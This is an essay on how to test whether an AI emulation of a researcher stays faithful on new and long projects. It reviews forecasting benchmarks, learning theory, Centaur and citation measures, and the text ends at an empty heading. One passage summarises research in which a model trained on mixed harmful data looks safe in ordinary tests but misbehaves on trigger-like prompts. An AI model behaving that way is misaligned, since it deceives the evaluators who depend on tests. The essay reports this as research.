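A later experiment, published on an online forum in 2026, used newer models and AI safety papers. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, split each of four recent papers into a main finding and the supporting and exploratory experiments that followed, then hid everything except the main finding. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper, in four separate runs. Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment. To match, a proposal had to vary the same thing in the same way, but it did not have to predict the right result.

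This test covers follow-up experiments within a paper, not a person's next paper, and the models weren't given a particular researcher's record to imitate. But users would want an emulation of Brandt to plan such experiments, among other things, and the results show how much the difficulty can depend on the paper.

The models' combined proposals covered all 8 hidden experiments for the easiest paper, and 10 of 12, 7 of 9 and 2 of 7 for the others. Individual models generally did less well, with the best averaging 6.5 of the 8 on the easiest paper and 2 of the 7 on the hardest. The share of hidden experiments that a model found varied more between papers (standard deviation 0.158) than between models (0.112). Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, matched or beat the stronger Fable 5 on all four papers.

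The hardest paper found that a model trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples can look safe in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful examples. The models predicted the two obvious extensions, varying the mixture and trying further safety training. They missed five experiments, all about inoculation prompting, and no model proposed a connection to that technique. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model under a prompt that asks for bad behaviour so that the behaviour does not spread to ordinary use. The author then revealed one of the five experiments and asked three of the models for the rest. In about a quarter of runs they found a close variant of the experiment they had been shown, but two of the remaining experiments did not appear in any of 35 runs.

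The models' other proposals for this paper included ideas that the author considers valid extensions. One was to give a tester the finished model without its training data and see whether the tester could discover what triggered the misbehaviour. A low score here means that a model failed to match what the real team did, but not necessarily that it lacked competence.

A commenter who was building a similar benchmark found an error in the original post, which said that two of the weaker models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, had memorised one of the papers. Haiku 4.5 had come out two months before that paper. The author conceded that the post gave the wrong training cutoffs and that its memorisation check was poor because it relied on the models to say whether they recognised a paper. Each model was then asked to name a paper's authors from its title. No model could name any author of the supposedly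 memorised paper. Three models named four of the hardest paper's five authors, which the author attributes to well-known earlier work by the same team. The commenter replied that it would be better to test what a model remembers of a paper's content, but both agreed that memorisation had probably not affected the results.

The three models that could connect the hardest paper with its team still missed most of what the team had done. This is only weak evidence about how well models follow researchers onto new topics, because the prompt instructed them to think like the authors but included none of the team's earlier papers.

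The commenter was more worried that the prompts had not brought out the models' full ability, and that the experiment had few runs and only four papers. With so few papers, the spread between them depends heavily on the one about harmful mixtures. The commenter also disputed the assumption that most papers consist of a main finding and the experiments that naturally follow from it. Many papers could have gone in several defensible directions, which makes predictions hard to grade. The commenter's own benchmark focuses on experiments needed to test the main claim. These are easier to score, but any competent researcher would propose them, so they reveal less about a particular person.

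### Matching professors to their later work

Models do much better when they only have to recognise a researcher's later work. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several forecasting tasks, including a group about university faculty. The models had access to each professor's publications from 2021 to 2024, and the correct answers came from the professor's 2025 papers. In 73 questions the model had to identify a professor's field, in 76 it had to match a professor with an anonymised paper or answer "none of these", and in 9 it had to identify the field of a set of recent papers.

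Without tools, the models answered almost no questions correctly. As agents that could search the publication records on an isolated computer, they answered about two-thirds correctly. Ye and colleagues report a gain of roughly 60 percentage points, which they attribute to the agents' ability to explore publication histories.

The size of the gain is somewhat misleading. The models without tools could not see the histories, so the comparison mostly shows that a professor's record helps identify that professor's work. Those models also scored near zero on the matching questions, where random guessing among five options would get a fifth right, so they were probably failing to give usable answers.

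Matching an anonymous paper to its professor requires much less than predicting the paper. An agent can pick the professor whose earlier papers share the most vocabulary with it, which is another form of persistence. Ye and colleagues do not compare the agents with a simple program that matches vocabulary, and they do not report separate results for professors who changed direction. A judge model that reviewed the agents' work on all the benchmark's tasks also found signs of luck or guessing in 43 per cent of the runs that ended in a correct answer. If Brandt's emulation can identify her 2025 papers among other researchers' papers, it has learned what she works on, but it may still be unable to predict how she would approach confinement.

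### Do models copy methods, or can the tests not tell?

Gu and colleagues conclude that current models imitate a researcher's behaviour without adopting the thinking behind it. There is good evidence for the first half, the imitation. The raters saw simple imitation in more than half of the answers based on earlier topics, and in the published examples the models reuse old datasets and techniques where the researcher did something else. A model that is given two old papers and told to use them as inspiration may be especially prone to this, since borrowing a method is the easiest way to follow that instruction.

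The second half is harder to establish because the two ways of measuring it give conflicting results. When GPT-5.1 had the researcher's earlier papers, the judge model gave its answers average scores of 4.14 to 4.45 on premises, strategy, logic and taboos. Under the judge's instructions, scores in that range mean that the answers captured the researcher's core ways of thinking. The human raters found a successful transfer of thinking in 2 per cent of answers under the same condition. The judge may be too generous, the raters may be too strict, or the two may be measuring different things.

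The judge gave high ratings even to answers from a model that had seen none of the researcher's papers, so it is probably too generous. In that case, high scores don't show that an emulation thinks like Brandt. The scores can't rule it out either, because a judge that hardly distinguishes a model given the researcher's papers from one given none might also miss a real improvement in fidelity. The human ratings are better evidence that the models failed, but they depend on the raters being able to recognise a researcher's way of thinking in an unfamiliar area.

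Gu and colleagues assume, drawing on psychological theories, that people keep a stable style of thinking across different situations. If Brandt instead adopts the habits of each field she enters, her work will have no common pattern for even a perfect emulation to find.

Brandt's testers could check some of this before they score any predictions. They could take papers she wrote after changing topics, mix them with other people's papers on the same problems, remove the names, and ask judges who know her earlier work to pick out hers by the reasoning alone. If the judges can do this, a low score for the emulation is informative. Otherwise, the testers can't tell whether the emulation failed to follow Brandt onto the new topic or the judges failed to notice that it had.

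## Does accuracy on the next paper carry over to distant problems and long projects?

Suppose that Paula Brandt's emulation passes its test and even stays accurate when her work moves from deception detectors to confinement. Its users will still want to give it problems much further from her past work and leave it working on them for months or years. A good score on 12 papers might not carry over, because the new problems are too distant or because small errors build up over a long project.

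### A bound on error far from the test

Learning theory has a formula for how much accuracy a predictor can lose with distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½*d* + λ

The bound covers yes-or-no predictions, so suppose the emulation predicts whether Brandt would take each possible approach to a problem. An error is a wrong prediction about Brandt, so the formula concerns how faithfully the emulation matches Brandt, not how competent it is.

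A next-paper test estimates the error on old cases. The divergence *d* measures how different the old and new cases are for the predictors that training could have produced. Each pair of those predictors has a rate of disagreement on old cases and another on new ones, and *d* is twice the largest difference between the two rates for any pair. If two predictors disagree on 5 per cent of the old cases and 85 per cent of the new ones, *d* is at least 1.6.

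λ is the sum of two error rates, one on old cases and one on new cases, for the single predictor that does best on both combined. It is large when no single rule fits both how Brandt handled the old problems and how she would handle the new ones, for instance because she would abandon her methods on the new ones.

For a problem close to Brandt's past work, the three terms might be 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so the emulation would be wrong at most 20 per cent of the time. For a distant problem they might be 0.10, 0.80 and 0.15. These add up to 1.05, and since an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent anyway, the bound no longer limits it. A better test score would hardly help, because even if the emulation made no errors on the old cases, the bound would still allow it to be wrong on about 95 per cent of the new ones.

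An empty bound doesn't mean the emulation will fail, because the bound allows for the worst predictor that training could have produced, and the actual emulation may be much better. The testers also can't calculate the bound for the new problems, because λ depends on what Brandt would do on them. They could estimate *d* without her answers if they had a collection of these problems. But a large language model can represent so many different predictors that some pair will almost certainly agree on the old cases and disagree on the new ones. The testers therefore need experiments to find out whether accuracy carries over in practice.

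### What experiments on other models found

The best-known evidence that accuracy carries over comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The paper tested a wide range of models on familiar data and on shifted data, such as new sets of photographs, satellite images from other years and regions, and wildlife-camera pictures from new places. On most of these shifts, models that did better on the familiar data usually did better on the shifted data too, and the relationship was close to linear once the accuracies were rescaled. The pattern was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue samples from a new hospital.

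Accuracy can drop from one test to another even when models' scores on the two tests lie along a straight line. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by closely following the original procedure. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though their ranking hardly changed. If emulations behaved like image classifiers, the one with the best next-paper score would probably also be the best on distant problems, but it could still be bad at them.

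The main evidence against carry-over comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers had almost identical scores on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on some altered images, such as pixelated ones. Medical models that read retinal photographs showed a similar pattern on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data.

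D'Amour and colleagues also explain the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate of new infections minus the rate of recovery. Suppose, to choose some numbers, that each infected person infects 0.35 others a day and that 10 per cent of the infected recover each day. Infections then grow at a rate of 0.25 a day, just as they would if each person infected 0.75 others a day and half of the infected recovered each day. Two forecasters, one assuming the first pair of rates and the other the second, would make the same predictions for the first weeks. But the first would expect about 97 per cent of the population to catch the disease eventually, and the second about 58 per cent. More data from the early weeks would not show which forecaster was right.

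These results are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models that did equally well on the ordinary test. Brandt's testers may be able to use a next-paper score to reject a poor emulation, but the score won't help them choose between two that both pass.

A later result further weakens the case for carry-over. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched the shifted test sets for groups of images that break the pattern. On some groups, sometimes including more than half of a test set, models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate. Averaging over the whole test set had hidden this. An emulation's average score on distant problems could likewise hide a group of problems on which it performs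 worse as it learns Brandt's habits more closely, and the unprecedented problems might be in that group.

### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about a model of human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. The new model, Centaur, reads a task's instructions and a participant's choices so far, then predicts the next choice. Centaur models people in general rather than one researcher, but it raises the same question of whether a good score carries over.

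Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than established cognitive models did in nearly every experiment. Binz and colleagues then tested it on a familiar task with a new cover story, which replaced spaceships with magic carpets. They also tested it on a gambling task with three options, when its training data had included only two-option versions, and on logical reasoning, which was missing from the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three tests, which is evidence that some of what it had learned carried over.

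In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur relies on the instructions by removing them from several tasks or replacing them with misleading ones. Centaur's predictions got worse, so it had been using the instructions to some extent. But on some tasks it still did better than the cognitive models, which suggests that it could predict a good deal from patterns in the choices alone. For example, people tend to repeat a choice that was just rewarded, and predicting that they will do so is the psychologists' version of the persistence baseline.

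Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. In a memory task, it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. A user who trusted Centaur as a general model of human thinking because of its scores would have been badly wrong about memory, even if this is an unfair test of a model trained to predict choices.

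When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, it is given the participant's real earlier choices. To simulate a participant, it has to continue from its own choices and their results. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur's behaviour then departed systematically from people's, even though it predicted single choices well. Binz and colleagues had run such simulations on a few tasks and found that Centaur behaved much like people, so how far it departs from human behaviour seems to depend on the task.

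Brandt's testers face the same problem if they give the emulation all of her real papers up to each target paper. Each prediction then starts from Brandt's actual work, so the emulation never has to build on its own earlier choices.

### Papers from after the training cutoff

Two studies from 2026 compare how well models perform on science from before and after their training cutoffs. Neither involves an emulation of one person, but both offer evidence about how much of a model's apparent skill is memory.

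*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into a game. The model starts with a paper's general topic and proposes a subtopic to investigate. A program accepts the proposal if it is similar enough to a subtopic in the real paper. Otherwise, the program gives a series of hints, the last of which names the intended step. The model then designs a study, receives a result, and decides whether to repeat the study, choose another subtopic or draw conclusions. No model explored more than about 35 per cent of the real subtopics.

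Four of the five models did worse on papers published after their training cutoff; DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. Cui interprets this as a boundary between interpolation and extrapolation. But a paper published after the cutoff can be no further from what a model has learned than an earlier one, just as Brandt's next paper can be routine. The models may have done better on the older papers because they had memorized something about them.

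The comparison is also shaky because dividing 30 papers by date leaves few on each side, and Cui warns that companies don't always disclose what their models were trained on. The cutoff dates are uncertain too. Cui lists September 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists January 2025 for the same model. A paper from the spring of 2025 would therefore fall before the cutoff in Cui's study but after it in the other.

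Wu and colleagues used far more material, 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, and found only modest differences between advances before and after a model's cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism for an advance from four options in 83 per cent of cases before its cutoff and 79 per cent after. This may differ from InquiTree's result because remembering a paper helps more when a model must reconstruct the whole investigation than when it answers a single narrow question.

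### Reasoning well and forecasting badly

The more important result from Wu and colleagues is that models' accuracy varied widely between types of question about the same advances. GPT-5.4 scored 79 per cent on questions about mechanisms, where guessing would have scored 25 per cent. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49 per cent of the time, and no model did better than 53 per cent. Always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. GPT-5.4 also expected advances an average of nine and a half months later than they appeared.

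One of the advances was a December 2025 finding about opioids. Drugs that make a receptor favour releasing a molecule called GTP over binding it increased the pain relief that mice got from morphine and fentanyl, without worsening the opioids' effects on their breathing and hearts. GPT-5.4 answered that no such result would appear by that date, because any particular narrow finding is unlikely. It then answered "yes" to a slightly altered, false version of the claim. When asked for a date, it guessed November 2029.

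This example suggests that the yes-or-no questions don't measure forecasting alone. A forecaster can reasonably doubt that a very specific result will appear by a given month, and telling a true claim from an altered one may depend on details that no forecaster could know. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50 per cent on events from before its cutoff, which it might have read about. If a model does no better on past events than on future ones, its score is weak evidence of how well it predicts more distant events.

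The open-ended questions are closer to a next-paper test. Wu and colleagues described a problem, asked each model to propose a method, and had a language model score the proposal from 0 to 10. The models scored between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility, but the highest score for matching the method scientists actually used was 3.3, by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored much higher than the older GPT-4o for specificity (6.2 against 2.9) and novelty (4.9 against 2.4), but its gain in matching the actual method was smaller (3.3 against 2.2).

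Feasibility is part of competence, and matching the real method is closer to fidelity, although here the real method is whatever some team happened to do. On this evidence, as models get stronger, their ability to propose workable research improves faster than their ability to predict which research people will do. A stronger underlying model may therefore give Brandt's emulation more useful ideas without making it much more like Brandt.

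Lack of information explains some of the errors. In a trial with 500 of the advances, models forecast better when they could search the web for material from before their cutoff, but they still made large errors. Scoring well on mechanisms also demands less than forecasting, because those questions, like the ones Ye and colleagues asked about professors, only require a model to recognise the right answer.

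### How errors build up over a long project

A paper is one step in a research programme, and each paper involves many smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run, whether to believe a result and when to give up. Suppose a project consists of 50 such decisions, and the emulation differs from Brandt on 2 per cent of them when it starts each one from a situation Brandt herself had reached.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied what happens when an imitator has to continue from its own choices. A mistake can take it into a situation that the expert never got into, where its training data contain no example of what to do. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away. For an error rate ε and a project of *T* steps, they proved that

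expected mistakes ≤ *T*²ε

With 50 steps and an error rate of 2 per cent, the bound is 50² × 0.02 = 50, or a mistake at every step. The result depends on how the errors are spread out and on whether the emulation can recover:

- If the emulation gets back on track immediately after each mistake, it makes 50 × 0.02 = 1 mistake on average.
- If it has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it has a 36 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, and makes about 19 on average.
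- If it always gets the first decision wrong but would have made the other 49 correctly from Brandt's own position, its average error rate is still 2 per cent. If it never recovers from the first mistake, it makes 50.

The last case is fairly realistic. The first decision in a project is usually which problem to work on and how to frame it, and a mistake there can make all the later work irrelevant. Testers who state the problem make that decision for the emulation, so they may never find out that it would decide badly.

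One remedy is DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The imitator works on a task while its developers record the situations it gets into. The expert says what she would have done in each, the developers add her answers to the training data, and the process repeats. The imitator then learns how the expert would recover from the imitator's mistakes.

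With this method the bound becomes roughly *uT*ε, where *u* is the most steps that a single mistake can ruin in the rest of the project and ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself gets into. If a mistake can ruin at most three steps, the bound for the 50-step project is 3 mistakes. If it can ruin everything that follows, *u* is 50 and the bound is back at 50. Asking the expert therefore helps most when the project can recover from mistakes.

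Brandt's papers are poor material for learning to recover from bad decisions, because they mostly show what she did after her own good ones. Her referee reports may be more useful, since they record how she responds when someone else makes a questionable choice. DAgger itself would require her to read the emulation's half-finished projects and say what she would do next. She could do this for a few projects, but not for those of thousands of fast copies. An emulation that asked for help only when it was unsure would take up less of her time.

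*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes the original bound less alarming by showing that ordinary imitation does not have to get worse as tasks get longer. The paper analyzes imitators trained to give high probability to everything the expert did over a whole task, which is also how developers train language models on text. If the total that can be gained or lost on a task is fixed, and the same model makes the decision at every step, the imitator does not necessarily need more complete demonstrations for longer tasks.

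The two results are consistent. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given and work out how large the total error can get. Foster and colleagues show that the error rate after training can fall as tasks get longer, because a long demonstration contains more information than a short one. So a 2 per cent error rate on single decisions doesn't mean that Brandt's emulation will fail at a 50-step project. Her testers would have to measure its error over whole projects to learn how well it does on them.

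The result depends on conditions that may not hold for Brandt. The imitator needs complete demonstrations, and a researcher may finish only a few long research programmes in her career and leave many of the decisions unrecorded. The analysis also assumes that training can produce a model that behaves like the expert. That may be false if Brandt changes how she thinks while she works.

### Losing critical judgement in a long inquiry

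The game in *InquiTree* provides a little experimental evidence about long projects. To test whether models would notice an error, Cui sometimes replaced a real result with a plausible false one. Cui counted the false result as caught if the model immediately asked to repeat the study.

When Cui showed the models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. In the game, they sometimes caught an even smaller share of the false results. Cui thinks models are less able to question what they have just read when they are also keeping track of a long investigation and trying to make progress.

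That explanation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In the first condition the models answered a direct question about validity, but in the game they had to decide to use a turn to repeat a study. They may have suspected a result was false and moved on anyway. They also repeated studies with false results far more often than studies with real ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Whatever the reason, if an emulation accepts a false result early in a project, the rest of the project builds on that result, and a test that scores one paper at a time would not reveal the problem.

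### Can a model imitate years of learning?

Compounding error concerns an imitator that drifts away from a fixed expert, but Brandt can change. If she spent five years on a new kind of problem, she might form concepts she doesn't have today, and an emulation would have to develop as she did.

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a network can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. He separates the algorithm that trains the imitator from the learning process it is meant to imitate. In his example, a language-model-style network is trained to imitate another program as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The other program improves because each round changes its weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. The imitator's weights are frozen once its training ends, so to continue the learner's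 progress, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could match a learner over many steps, because it could search all possible programs and find the learner's actual algorithm. A real network can only find the closest approximation it is able to compute. In practice, he says, the only way to know what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

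For people, this means a model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because the training data include writing by plenty of people who know it. But it can't imitate how Joe learned it, or at least not well enough to keep imitating him through years of building a field that doesn't exist yet.

A commenter objects that a language model can do some of its learning outside its frozen network, by writing notes to itself and reading them later. If it works out what a matrix is, it can write down a good explanation and use that to work out the next idea. Models already do this on a small scale when they note where to look the next time they meet a certain kind of bug.

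Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given a textbook on the subject. He predicts that the model could not solve problems that go beyond the book. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, but the model reads the book afresh for every word it writes, and each reading allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. Its own notes are more text that it doesn't understand. A human student would also find the book unintelligible at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could understand it.

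The commenter agrees that models are currently bad at this kind of learning, but disputes that it is impossible. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a good enough note can pass on the result of many earlier steps in a form that takes few steps to understand. Further training could teach a model to write such notes and to notice when one hasn't worked. The process might be messy and very inefficient, but the commenter notes that the human invention of linear algebra was too. Another commenter found Byrnes's argument about the limited number of steps convincing, but wondered whether a fairly simple change to the network's design would get around the limit.

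Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides rely on indirect evidence. He cites the billions that companies spend on training data, and reports from people doing very original work that models fall back on familiar concepts. A sceptical commenter points out that ten years ago the same argument might have seemed to rule out a model that can do eight hours of a programmer's work, including navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes answers that such work involves no real learning for a system that has read billions of lines of code, because it only has to combine things it already knows in new ways.

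Instead of freezing the emulation's weights, developers could let it update them as it works, and train it so that these updates match how Brandt's thinking changes. Supporters of this approach would say that it is still imitation, since people learn and a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. Suitable training data would be hard to find, because finished papers contain little about how Brandt went from confusion to understanding. If the developers instead let the emulation learn by pursuing some other goal, such as a high score on experiments, it could become more competent, but its earlier fidelity to Brandt would be weak evidence about what it had become.

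Even if Byrnes is right, an emulation of Brandt as she is today could be enough for problems that only take new combinations of ideas she and her field already have. He also allows that future models might reproduce what a large group of brilliant people could work out in a minute, but not what they could work out in a hundred years. His objection applies fully to problems that would take Brandt years and change how she thinks.

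Her testers can look for early signs of this by comparing two copies of the emulation. The first would predict all 12 papers from what Brandt had written by the end of 2024. The testers would update the second with each real paper before it predicted the next one. If the first copy falls further behind the second over time, it is probably missing something that Brandt learned after the cutoff. With only 12 papers the trend would be hard to see, and part of any gap would come from outside events that no emulation could have foreseen.

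## Would testing on surprising or disruptive papers be better?

Harder targets could make the next-paper test more informative because trajectory copiers would pass it less often. Suppose Paula Brandt's testers score only papers in which she broke with her earlier work, and 30 per cent of faithful emulations pass but only 5 per cent of copiers do. If the testers are again 20 per cent confident at the start that the emulation is faithful, a pass raises their confidence to 60 per cent. A failure lowers it only to about 16 per cent, because most faithful emulations fail too.

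These rates are invented, and the advantage disappears if faithful emulations rarely pass. If the targets were as hard as the inoculation-prompting experiments that every model missed in the safety paper, all emulations would fail, and the testers couldn't tell the faithful ones from the rest.

Copiers fail when Brandt departs from her own habits. The existing measures of surprise and disruption track how much a paper surprises its field and how much it changes what later researchers cite, not how far it departs from its author's habits.

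### Surprise as improbability

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) measures surprise as low probability under a model of past research. It treats each paper as a combination of contents (its keywords) and a combination of contexts (the journals it cites). The model gives every keyword a set of weights over hidden dimensions, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. The predicted frequency of a combination is higher if its keywords probably belong to the same dimension and if each keyword is popular.

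Suppose there are two dimensions, and the keyword "language model" has weights of (0.9, 0.1) while "deception" has weights of (0.8, 0.2). The probability that both belong to the same dimension is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If "soil chemistry", with weights of (0.1, 0.9), replaces "deception", the probability falls to 0.18. For equally popular keywords, the model therefore predicts that the second combination will appear about a quarter as often as the first.

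After training on earlier years, the model could tell a real combination of keywords from a random one at least 95 per cent of the time in biomedicine, physics and patents. This comparison is easy because random keywords rarely make sense together. Shi and Evans acknowledge that it falls short of predicting which papers will appear. Still, such a model could let testers rank Brandt's later papers by how surprising they were, using only information from before the cutoff.

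The ranking would be crude, since two papers with the same keywords can take opposite approaches. It would also measure surprise to the field, and a paper can surprise the field even if it is routine for its author. Shi and Evans found that surprising successes came mostly from what they call expeditions, in which researchers publish for an audience far from their own field. The most unusual expeditions in biomedicine were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited 10 per cent. But if Brandt adapted her usual detector to find false entries in patient records and published it in a medical journal, a copier that always proposes that detector would get the method right, even though the paper might surprise doctors.

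*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) uses a language model instead. A text's perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to its words, given the words before them. Zhang and Evans calculated perplexity for over two million abstracts published just after the training cutoffs of five open models, so the models could not have memorised them. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists had named as surprising had higher perplexity on average than those named as unsurprising. Unusual wording can also raise perplexity, though substituting synonyms changed the scores by less than half a standard deviation.

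Testers could adapt this method to one person by training a model further on Brandt's earlier papers and choosing the later papers it predicts least well. They should not use the same copier for choosing papers and for the later comparison. If they pick papers because a copier failed on them, that copier is guaranteed a low score, and they still don't know how often other copiers would pass.

### The disruption index

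The disruption index is based on citations that come after a paper. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite only the target, *b* the number that cite both the target and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. Then

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, *D* is 40/100, or 0.4. The index runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when later researchers cite a paper but not the work it built on. Most papers score close to zero because their references include well-known works that many later papers cite without citing the paper itself. If *c* were 3,920 instead of 20, *D* would be 0.01.

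Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index mainly shows whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced a rival model by Pauling and Corey, scores 0.96. A 1999 paper on the Human Genome Project has a similar number of citations but scores −0.017. Lin and colleagues also compared the index with the judgement of 20 scholars, who had named papers that disrupted or consolidated their fields. A randomly chosen disruptive paper scored higher than a randomly chosen consolidating one 83 per cent of the time. That is good evidence for the index on famous papers, but Brandt's testers would have to rank one person's ordinary papers.

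Critics doubt that the index measures innovation at all. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 from just three later papers, two that cite it but none of its references and one that cites it along with some of its references. When they ranked countries by the share of papers with a positive score, Iraq and Nigeria came first, at 57.5 and 56 per cent, while China had 26.9 per cent. They suspect that the index partly reflects the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems.

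Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that a single citation can move a paper from 1 to −1 on the disruption index. Suppose two papers announce the same discovery, and every later paper cites both but none of the older work. Each scores 1. If one of the two cites the other, every later paper cites both the citing paper and one of its references, so the citing paper's score drops to −1. Kim and colleagues also found that their own measure, which uses the wider citation network, significantly predicted whether a paper had won a Nobel Prize after accounting for citation counts, but a paper's rank on the disruption index did not.

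Problems with the data can also distort the scores. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) shows that longer reference lists push scores towards zero, which makes papers from different decades hard to compare. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes a widely reported decline in disruptiveness to database entries with no recorded references, which get the top score as soon as anyone cites them. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that the critics' dataset had three times as many such entries as the original one, and that nearly 100 studies have found the decline. The dispute concerns averages over millions of papers, but one incomplete entry could put an ordinary paper at the top of Brandt's list. Leibel and Bornmann's literature review, *What do we know about the disruption index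 in scientometrics?* (2023), concludes that the index needs more validation before anyone uses it to evaluate research.

Brandt's testers would also have to wait years for final scores. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) uses a common version of the index that counts citations for five years after publication, so a paper from 2025 would have no final score until 2030. Even five years may be too short, because Lin and colleagues report that small teams look less disruptive than large ones with a five-year window but more disruptive once the window is longer than about ten years.

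### Why a disruptive paper may be predictable

Even a flawless disruption index would measure what other people did after Brandt's paper came out, not how far it departed from her earlier work. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, give the example of Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers. Its seven references were standard works that any young logician might have cited, so a measure based on unusual combinations of cited journals would rate it as conventional. Yet it scores 0.71 on the disruption index. Across 41 million papers, Li and colleagues found that novelty measured by journal combinations was negatively correlated with disruption. Testers who choose disruptive papers will therefore tend to get papers that cite more ordinary combinations of journals.

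Li and colleagues also found that methods are more often disruptive than theories. Brandt's most disruptive paper might present the third version of her detector, released with convenient software and cited by everyone in place of earlier detectors. A copier could easily have predicted that paper. If she gave up detectors for something entirely different and nobody noticed, the index would not rate the new paper as disruptive, even though it is the one the testers most wanted.

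A disruptive idea can also be predictable to people who know nothing about its author. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Kim and colleagues argue that simultaneous discoveries are common. If several researchers were close to the same idea, a strong language model might predict it without access to any of Brandt's papers.

### Research pivots and the pandemic

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measure how far researchers move from their own earlier work, which is closer to what the testers need. They compare the mix of journals that a new paper cites with the mix that its author cited before. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two mixes, so it is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no journals in common. For example, if 80 per cent of Brandt's earlier references were to journal A and 20 per cent to journal B, a new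 paper that divides its references equally between B and a new journal, C, would score 0.83.

Across millions of papers, Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots from researchers' earlier work were associated with lower impact. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent of the most distant papers. This seems to conflict with the success of expeditions in Shi and Evans. However, Shi and Evans measure expeditions by where researchers publish, whereas Hill and colleagues measure pivots by what researchers cite, so someone who takes familiar literature to an unfamiliar audience makes a long expedition but a small pivot.

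Researchers who choose to pivot may have prepared for years, or may be leaving a field in which they were doing badly. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural experiment, because it drew many researchers to a new subject at once for a reason unrelated to their earlier work. Hill and colleagues found that COVID-19 papers had more impact than other papers on average, but that impact was still lower the further researchers had moved from their earlier work.

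Testers could borrow this design by training emulations of several hundred researchers on work published before 2020, describing the new virus to each one, and asking how its researcher would approach the problem. Because everyone faced the same problem, the testers could check whether each emulation's answer matched what its own researcher did better than it matched what others in the same field did. If the comparison included other fields, an emulation could pass just by predicting that an economist would study the economy.

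But current language models have been trained on the pandemic literature. A model trained only on older text would be much weaker, unless someone built a large one for the purpose. For alignment researchers, the release of an unexpected kind of AI system could serve as a more recent shock. Either way, testers who averaged results over hundreds of people would learn how well a method of building emulations works, but less about whether Brandt's emulation is one of the good ones.

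### Few targets, hindsight and outside causes

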